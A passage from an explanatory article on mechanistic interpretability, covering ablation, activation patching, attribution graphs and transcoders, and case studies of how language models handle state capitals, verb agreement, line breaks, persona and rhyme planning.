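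The labels would also cover only the neurons, so they wouldn't explain why an attention head at the final "the" takes most of its information from "tea". Even if each neuron represented only one thing, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and all of them write to a residual stream only a few thousand numbers wide. That many directions can't all be at right angles, so some of the neurons' outputs must overlap.

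Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He also argues that a word like "deception" is only a starting point, since the parts of a model that contribute to deception probably have a finer structure that researchers can only discover by looking. Tests of practical usefulness have given mixed results so far. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

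Other researchers have begun to look for neurons that work in groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identified the neurons that most influenced Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on ten million prompts, linked those that repeatedly appeared together, and searched the resulting network for clusters. In one case, the researchers kept a group of six neurons, along with four that are always on, and removed everything else the neuron blocks did in the same six layers. The model's predictions stayed largely the same. Many of the ten million prompts remain unexplained, perhaps because the search missed the relevant groups or because some computations don't depend on a small number of neurons.

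## Tracing how one word is chosen

Probes and neuron labels describe what a model's internal states represent, but they don't show which ones the model used when it chose "cup". Researchers test that with an *intervention*, in which they change an internal state during a run and observe how the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

In *ablation*, a researcher deletes a state by setting a neuron, an attention head's output or a direction in the residual stream to zero, or to its average over many texts, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If the probability of "cup" falls from 66% to 20%, the model probably relied on what she removed. A small change is less informative, because models often have several routes to the same output and one may make up for the loss of another. Ablation can also put the model in a condition that never occurs with ordinary text, so a bad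 output may only show that the model is damaged.

*Activation patching* copies a state from one run into another. The researcher needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with Oakland, a city in California. The right continuations are Austin and Sacramento. As a measure she might take the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". Suppose this is −4 for the Dallas prompt and 6 for the Oakland prompt. She then runs the Dallas prompt again, but after layer 10 she replaces the list of numbers at "Dallas" with the list she recorded at "Oakland". If the measure rises to 3.5, the patch has recovered three quarters of the difference between the two runs:

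(3.5 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 0.75

By repeating this at every layer and position, she can map where the model holds the information that distinguishes the prompts. The copied state at least comes from a real text, although its new surroundings are artificial. The score becomes unstable when the two original runs barely differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, notes that it can also exceed 1 or fall below 0.

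*Steering* adds a direction to the model's internal state, as Anthropic did when it turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. This shows how a direction can change the output, but not whether it affects the output when the model runs normally. Without steering, the bridge feature would surely have played no part in most of the conversations it changed.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. A circuit is necessary if removing it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model carries activations from a different prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

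Patching every component separately is slow. One automated method removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Another uses the model's gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once, which is much faster but can miss effects that depend on combinations of connections. Both methods usually produce circuits made of whole attention heads and neuron blocks, and a diagram of these is hard to read as an explanation. An *attribution graph* is meant to be easier to read. It shows which features influenced which others, and by how much, when the model produced one token.

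### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024.

The first step is to train a *transcoder*. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder reads what goes into a neuron block and tries to produce what comes out, using only a few features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer's block and of every later one:

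a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here *x_ℓ* is the residual stream at layer ℓ, *a_ℓ* lists the activations of that layer's features, and *ŷ_ℓ* is the imitation of the neuron block's output *y_ℓ*. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the following loss, summed over all layers and features:

loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

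The two terms serve the same purposes as in a sparse autoencoder, but this penalty uses tanh, which levels off. A very active feature therefore adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total approximates the number of active features. The penalty also includes ‖w_i‖, the length of the feature's output weights, so the researchers don't have to hold that length fixed.

Features that write to many layers make the graphs shorter. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, ordinary one-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the original model really does process Copenhagen in a series of steps, the graph omits them.

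The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it did not reproduce roughly a fifth of the neuron blocks' output.

Next, the researchers replace the neuron blocks with the transcoder to get a *replacement model*. They tested this on an 18-layer research model, using only prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The best replacement had the same most probable token as the original on half of these prompts, which isn't good enough to explain a particular word. So for each prompt they study, they calculate the difference between the neuron blocks' real output and the transcoder's imitation at every layer and position, and add it back as a fixed quantity. These quantities appear in the graph as *error nodes*. With them, the replacement gives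 exactly the original's output on that prompt. This doesn't show that the two models work in the same way, because the correction would produce the same match with a useless transcoder.

The researchers also freeze attention. They record how much each head read from each position in the original run (0.6 from "tea" and 0.3 from "poured", in the earlier invented example) and treat those weights as constants, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. A head then copies fixed proportions of earlier lists. Between one feature and the next, nothing is left except multiplication by constants and addition, which makes it possible to divide up the credit exactly:

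contribution of s to t = a_s × w_s→t

The source feature's activation is *a_s*, and the weight *w_s→t* is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input through all the direct routes along the residual stream and the frozen heads. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature (activation 4, weight 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals (activation 3, weight 0.4) and 0.8 from an error node. Its total input is 4.0, half of it from the Texas feature. If the Austin feature's threshold is 1, it would stay active after the Texas feature was deleted, but at half its original activation.

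Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of such connections, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs and scale the inputs of each node to add up to one, which makes the shares in the example 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the "Austin" feature supplies 0.4 of the input to the final logit, the path from Texas through that feature has a strength of 0.2, and if Texas also supplies 0.1 directly, its total influence is 0.3. With all the shares in a matrix *A*, one formula adds up the paths of every length:

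B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The researchers keep the most influential nodes, up to a chosen threshold. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, where the model had to complete an acronym. Completeness here measures the share of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
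|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the remaining features. They read texts that activate each feature, look at which tokens it promotes, and group features that play a similar role on this prompt into *supernodes*. The grouping is a matter of judgement, and the labels are often broader than the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. A supernode labelled "say 'during'" would therefore combine several narrower features. Newer work automates some of this process. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*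 (2025) proposes a way to form the supernodes automatically.

The graph describes only the replacement model, so what it implies about the original is still a hypothesis. To test it, the researchers suppress a supernode in the original model, often by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the order. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers ahead but much worse many layers ahead. The researchers also typically tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, so their experiments are better evidence that a route exists than of how much it matters.

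### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by recalling the continuation of a nearly identical sentence from its training data. Both methods would give the same answer, so nobody can tell from the answer which one the model used.

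In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals in general, and "Dallas" activates features for Texas. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin", and both also raise its logit directly. Some connections run straight from the Dallas features to the Austin features, so the model appears to use this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas at the same time.

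The researchers tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "Austin" features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "capital" features instead, the features for naming a capital weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that wasn't a capital.

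The most direct test was to replace Texas with California inside the model. To find the features that stood for California, they ran the Oakland version of the prompt, which produced a graph of the same shape. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas.

A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. The later part of the computation evidently takes whichever state the features represent and finds its capital. In the earlier experiment, the Texas features weren't enough to produce "Austin" when the features for naming a capital were suppressed. This suggests that strongly activating the California features probably doesn't bring up Sacramento by association alone. Association is a more plausible explanation for some of the other swaps, because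 places that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger push. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into the circuit. None of the swaps shows how much of the probability of "Austin" normally comes through Texas and how much comes through the shortcut.

The summary "Dallas, Texas, Austin" also leaves out much of the graph. One of the Texas features usually responds to text about the state's law and government, which has no obvious bearing on this prompt. Another feature, in a late layer, activates when "Austin" is the likely next word and makes it less likely. The researchers suspect that features like this regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why such features are so common.

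### What the graphs leave out

An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced the part that the transcoder failed to imitate, so tracing stops there. In one graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the other 39% to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a case where Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software. The request was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, and almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Strange text is where people would most like an explanation, but it is unlike most of what the transcoder was trained on.

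Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't show why attention heads read from where they do. When Haiku is asked when the Second World War ended and given three dates, it chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces "B" to a feature that is active just after the letter in the list of options, but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened when the heads selected where to read. For the Dallas prompt, likewise, it shows what the heads carried forward from "Dallas" but not why they read from that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and includes the results in the graphs.

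By default, the graphs also show only active features. Sometimes a model writes a word because a feature was inactive, for example when a familiar name suppresses the features that would otherwise lead the model to say it can't answer. To see this in a graph, a researcher has to guess which of the millions of inactive features to add.

Using a transcoder with 30 million features, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they call this figure difficult to quantify precisely. Their published cases, which include rhyme planning and mental arithmetic, come from these successes, and even there the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of Haiku is understood. It also doesn't predict the success rate for ordinary use, because the researchers didn't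 choose the prompts as a representative sample. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

If neurons are as readable as Cammarata claims, researchers might be able to skip the transcoder. A graph of the original neurons would need no error nodes, because it would not replace any part of the model with an imitation. Ameisen and colleagues tried using neurons as nodes in 2025, after removing weak activations, and transcoders did substantially better on all their measures. But this was before Goodfire's newer methods of describing neurons.

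### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments, because Claude's weights are secret. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for building attribution graphs of open-weight models, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. The library also lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes.

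A joint review on Neuronpedia by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode describes follow-up work. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in much the same way as Haiku. Texas features become active first and features for saying "Austin" follow, again with shortcuts that skip Texas. This is useful confirmation because a different company trained the model, but it is not fully independent. Participants in an Anthropic programme wrote the library, and any distortion that transcoders introduce could affect both results. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the method. In Llama 3.2 1B, other researchers found features that mark the end of a clause, and changing them altered how the model continued an ambiguous fragment.

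Goodfire got a less tidy result when it studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. An earlier team had worked out a circuit for this by other means. Goodfire found a feature that is active only for years ending close to 11 and promotes larger numbers, and others that promote large numbers whatever the year. One feature promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The review says that these findings differ somewhat from the earlier circuit and that the narrow features are probably a result of how transcoders are trained. The difference raises the wider question of whether several circuits can fit the same behaviour equally well.

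Researchers have kept extending the tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models that process images as well as text, although human experts still work out the final circuit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder circuits to study planning and limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Barez and colleagues describe new versions of the gradient method that find a circuit for a single prompt in the original model, without using a replacement model.

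Each attribution graph covers only one token of one text. It can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores state capitals in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graphs to a record of a program's run, rather than the program itself, and suggest merging the graphs of many related prompts to get closer to the model's general method.

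## What is known about grammar, word choice and style

Some parts of writing follow rules that apply to millions of sentences. If a model has learned such a rule, it should use the same components for many of those sentences. Grammar is the easiest place to look for these components, because grammatical questions usually have a clear right answer.

### Subject-verb agreement

A sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because its subject is "keys". A program that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would write "is". To get this right, a model has to register that "keys" is plural, carry that information past "cabinet" and use it to choose the verb.

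*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) shows how an older kind of network made verbs agree with their subjects. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries its memory forward in a fixed set of units. The researchers set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn. Zeroing one unit cut accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car greet the guy" from 92% to 48%, roughly chance. Zeroing another had a similar effect when the subject was singular and the distracting noun plural. Each of these two units stored the subject's number and was largely unaffected by the nouns that followed. Both had strong connections to a third unit, which tracked whether a phrase separated the subject from its verb. The network could still handle simple sentences after losing any one unit, because other units also stored the number of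 the most recent noun.

A transformer doesn't need to protect a memory in this way, since an attention head can read directly from the word "keys". Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the route by which the subject's number reaches the verb in Pythia-70M, a very small open model. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they found two pathways. One detects the number of the main subject and promotes matching verbs in general. The other detects the boundaries of the inserted clause and uses them to move the subject's number to the end of the clause. The smaller circuit that they labelled by hand had 86 nodes and reproduced only about a fifth of the model's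 performance.

The advantage of features over neurons may not last. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) cites newer work in which neuron circuits were as small as feature circuits. Its own circuit for agreement in the larger pythia-1b has just 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons act at the subject. They are very active for plural nouns, but no more active for singular nouns than for words that aren't nouns. The head carries the information to the last position, where the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Some favour the correct form and some oppose it, rather like the late feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made "Austin" less likely.

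To test the circuit, researchers measured the correct verb's log probability minus the wrong verb's. They then replaced the circuit's activations, first with averages over many sentences and then with activations from a partner sentence, such as "The key to the cabinet".

| Condition | Average gap | Typical odds, correct to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3.48 | 32 to 1 |
| Circuit set to its average | 0.76 | 2 to 1 |
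| Circuit copied from the partner sentence | −2.29 | 1 to 10 |

Setting the circuit's activations to their average removed 78% of the gap. The copied activations moved the gap 83% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48, which would have been a complete reversal. The results were nearly as good on sentences from Wikipedia, but the circuit failed when an adverb was added. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim that the circuit is complete. They also left out the first layer's neuron block, because the model breaks down without it. The circuit therefore explains how the model carries the number of "keys" forward better than how it recognises that "keys" is plural.

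Copies of pythia-1b saved during training show that the model had learned agreement after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that point, agreement depended mostly on two heads other than the one in the final circuit. That head took over later, while accuracy stayed high (99% at step 2,000 and about 95% at the end). Good grammar is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism behind it, and an explanation of one version of a model may not hold for the next.

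The final model's errors all involved a distracting noun whose number differed from the subject's. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that models struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find hard, and suggests that the models may have learned specific patterns instead of a general rule. The circuit in pythia-1b looks fairly general, since activations taken from one type of sentence could control the verb in another, but a general mechanism can still be vulnerable to interference.

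Singular seems to be the default in these models. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, removed "plural" features from the subject in prompts like "the men in the park", and Pythia-70M switched to singular verbs. Adding the features made it switch to plural verbs, but features for "singular" were less effective. This agrees with the plural-detecting neurons in pythia-1b, a model that preferred singular verbs whatever the subject in its first few hundred training steps. The LSTM had a separate unit for singular subjects, so other solutions are possible. Solinsky and Pakhomov got similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb, so a probe could detect information that the model doesn't use to choose the verb.

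Most of the detailed circuits come from small models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the study of subject-verb agreement to models with up to 32 billion parameters and describes an intervention that makes them write verbs that don't agree with their subjects in number. The intervention acts only where "is", "are", "was" and "were" are likely next words, which limits the damage to the rest of the text.

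### Repetition and copying

A model also has to keep names consistent within a text, even names it never saw in training. Suppose a story introduces a Mr Pemberton, whose name consists of two tokens, "Pem" and "berton". When "Pem" appears again, the model can find the token that followed it the first time and copy it.

Components called *induction heads* do this, relying on another head in an earlier layer. At the first "berton", the earlier head adds information about the preceding token, "Pem", to the residual stream. At the second "Pem", the induction head's query matches positions that contain this information, so the head reads from "berton" and raises its logit. Because the procedure depends on matching tokens rather than on their meaning, it also works for invented words and random strings.

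A 2022 paper by Catherine Olsson and others linked induction heads to *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The evidence was causal for small models made only of attention heads, but mostly correlational for larger ones. The simple induction mechanism explains how a model copies a name, but not how it continues the style of a passage. A standard attribution graph would also largely miss this mechanism, because it treats attention as fixed.

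### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model chooses a word for its meaning by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the graph for each prompt, features for smallness and for antonyms led to features for largeness. Other features, some active at the opening quotation mark, tracked the language of the prompt and promoted the right word in that language. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

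The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in each language.
- They replaced the smallness features with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that track the language, and the model gave the same answer in a different language.

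These results are good evidence that the model represents the meaning separately from the language. But the answer changed only when the synonym features were about four times as active as normal, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how the model balances these influences in ordinary text. The step that turns "small" into "large" also remains unclear, because the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where attention heads read from, which the graphs don't show.

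To measure how common such sharing is, the researchers ran paragraphs and their translations through the model, then divided the number of features active for both versions by the number active for either. Features in the middle layers were shared more than those in the first and last layers, which were mostly specific to one language. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. English was still privileged, because the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English words.

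"Small" is a convenient test because it has an obvious opposite. A writer more often chooses between "large", "big" and "vast", and the experiment doesn't explain how a model makes that choice.

### Where to break a line

Many documents in a model's training data have lines of a fixed maximum width, such as old emails and court rulings. To continue one, a model has to predict a newline character whenever the next word won't fit. This is difficult because the model's input doesn't include the number of characters in each token.

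*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", uses 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

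The count begins in the first two layers. Several attention heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last newline, multiply by about four, the average length of a token in characters, and correct for unusually long or short ones. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve that twisted through six dimensions, somewhat like a helix. The curve keeps the 150 values far enough apart to distinguish without the very large activations that some of them would need on a straight line. A linear probe could predict the count very well (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), but that doesn't show that the model stores it along one direction.

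It also makes the character count easy to compare with the line width. The model represents the width of the previous line on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to align with the other at a small offset. The query and key then match best when the count is slightly below the line width, and the head reads from the previous newline. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model uses several heads with different offsets. Features in later layers combine the number of characters left with the length of the likely next word, and make a newline more likely if the word is too long to fit.

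Deleting the six-dimensional space had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a newline. Substituting the average activations for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also used the mechanism to find an unexpected way to make the model fail, which is more convincing evidence than an explanation that only fits the model's successes. In records of software changes, "@@" marks a place where a new count might sensibly start, and some of the counting heads read from it. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a newline, which had previously had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

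Even here, the researchers don't know how the model combines several earlier lines to estimate the width, or how it handles a next word that consists of several tokens. They suspect that the mechanism was so clear because models are very good at this task. At first they used only probes and patching, and made little progress because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the account in Llama 3.1 8B by training the model to bring its representations of character count closer to an ideal helix, without correcting its output. Its average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training, which supports the idea that the curve matters. However, in a parallel experiment on adding months to a date, the same kind of training raised accuracy from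 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying only the improved representations into the original model raised it to just 37.3%, so the training must have changed something else that mattered.

### Tone and persona

A sentence can be grammatical and neatly laid out and still sound wrong for its purpose. For tone, researchers have mostly looked for directions in the residual stream. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train assistants, describes *persona vectors*, a 2025 method that starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The method compares responses that show the trait with responses that don't:

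v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

new list = old list + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also use *v* as a probe to monitor the trait without changing anything.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to a model's whole character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The main difference among the roles was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. The *assistant axis* is the direction from the average role to this default.

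Steering a model along an internal direction, away from its assistant persona, changed both its style and the identity it gave. When Qwen was playing a debugger and was asked its name, it normally gave its own, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose. The direction doesn't isolate style, because steering also changed how readily the models gave harmful answers. Someone who wanted shorter sentences or plainer words would need a more specific direction.

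The experiments also suggest where the default voice comes from. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma, which has had only pretraining, on the same responses, they found almost the same main directions. They then steered base models towards the assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Later training therefore seems to have built the assistant largely out of helpful human characters already learned in pretraining, and then added facts such as being an AI. The same steering made the base version of Llama less likely to describe itself as creative or curious. This does not establish a link with the blandness of much chatbot prose, because the researchers classified the traits that the text mentioned, not how it was written.

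They conclude that later training ties a model to this default only loosely. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, but drifted away when users shared emotional troubles, pressed them about their own nature or asked for a particular authorial voice. A model's position depended mostly on the latest message, which may be why a single instruction can change the tone of a whole reply.

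### Paragraphs, rhythm, argument and omission

The experiments on agreement, antonyms and line breaks all had an outcome that fits in one token, so researchers could change something inside the model and see, for example, whether "is" became more likely relative to "are". None of them explains how a model organises a paragraph, and an equivalent comparison is hard to define. A paragraph break may be a single token, but the reason for it can be spread over the previous two hundred words, and a break one sentence later might have been just as good.

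Rhythm is perhaps closest to what researchers can already study, since models can count characters and sometimes represent a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. But good rhythm also depends on stress and on how the length of one sentence relates to the next, which neither the line-break mechanism nor the persona directions cover. To write an argument, a model has to keep track of which claims the text has made and which still need support. The two steps from Dallas to Austin happen within one forward pass, whereas an argument develops over many sentences, each of which becomes part of the input for the next.

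Omissions may be the hardest part of a model's writing to trace. If a model leaves out an example, there is no token from which to start an attribution graph, and a researcher would first have to guess which of many sentences the model might have written.

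## Whether models plan ahead as they write

A line of verse that ends on a good rhyme reads as if its writer chose the rhyme before starting the line. A language model produces one token at a time, but it could still prepare for tokens beyond the next one, because later positions can use what it computes at each earlier one. For example, in "She poured the tea into the", the residual stream at the last "the" could contain information that doesn't help the model choose "cup" but becomes useful five words later.

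Training can encourage this. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that the standard procedure adjusts the computation at position *i* according to its effect on the prediction there and on all later ones:

adjustment at i = effect on loss at i + effect on loss at i+1 + effect on loss at i+2 + …

Only the first term concerns the token the model is about to write. The others reward the model for computing whatever will help it later, so a model that produces one token at a time can still plan. Whether models do plan depends on what they learned in training.

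### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* defines a model as planning only if it does both forward and backward planning. In *forward planning*, the model internally represents a word or idea that comes later than the next token, and this representation causes the model to write it. In *backward planning*, the same representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one.

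Without the requirement of backward planning, too much would count as planning. When a model continues "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called. Predicting later tokens from a model's activations is even weaker evidence of planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting needs no plan.

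Completing "Someone who handles financial records is" does require backward planning. The next word should be "an" only because the word after it will be "accountant".

### The rabbit and the carrot

The best-known evidence of planning comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word. At that point, features for the right sound and the right subject would combine to favour "rabbit".

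Their attribution graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break, before the model had begun the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the last word.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break in Haiku itself, and the model ended its line with "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and activated a "green" feature from a different poem, one position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break, not at any of the words nearer the end.

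These results establish forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers traced what led the model to write "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and had the model rewrite the whole second line. It ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme, but the model still wrote a grammatical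 line that ended with the injected word.

Some of the published successes are less impressive. After a line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to set up "green". The model ended another line with "hare" when researchers injected "rabbit". This suggests that the features represent the animal at least as much as the word, which would make them less useful for rhyming.

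The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a plan that researchers insert. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, which is a better guide to how often Haiku makes its own plans. They suggest that their transcoder may have missed the relevant features in the other poems, or that the model may not always plan.

### Preparation or by-product

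Researchers had found traces of later words in models before the rabbit experiment. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the tokens after the next one from the internal state at a single token in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own more than 48% of the time.

This could happen without any preparation. Suppose a model has read "The detective opened the". Representing the text as a crime story helps the model choose the next word, and also helps with a word like "murder" ten tokens later. Wu and colleagues call such by-products *breadcrumbs*. The alternative, *pre-caching*, is that the model computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token.

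To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues removed the later terms from the training adjustment, so that each position learned only from its own prediction. A model trained this *myopic* way can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. If ordinary training gives better predictions, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built an artificial task where pre-caching should help a lot. The model reads a sequence of random numbers. At most steps it only repeats the current number *x*, but with probability *p* it must instead give the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers. Computing sin(10*x*) for the current number is therefore never useful at the current step, and when *p* is 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that it won't be used at any later step either. Linear probes on the first layer showed that the model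 trained in the ordinary way computed it anyway. That model had a loss of 0.096, while the myopic model had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

Ordinary English gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2 and 124 million parameters from scratch:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
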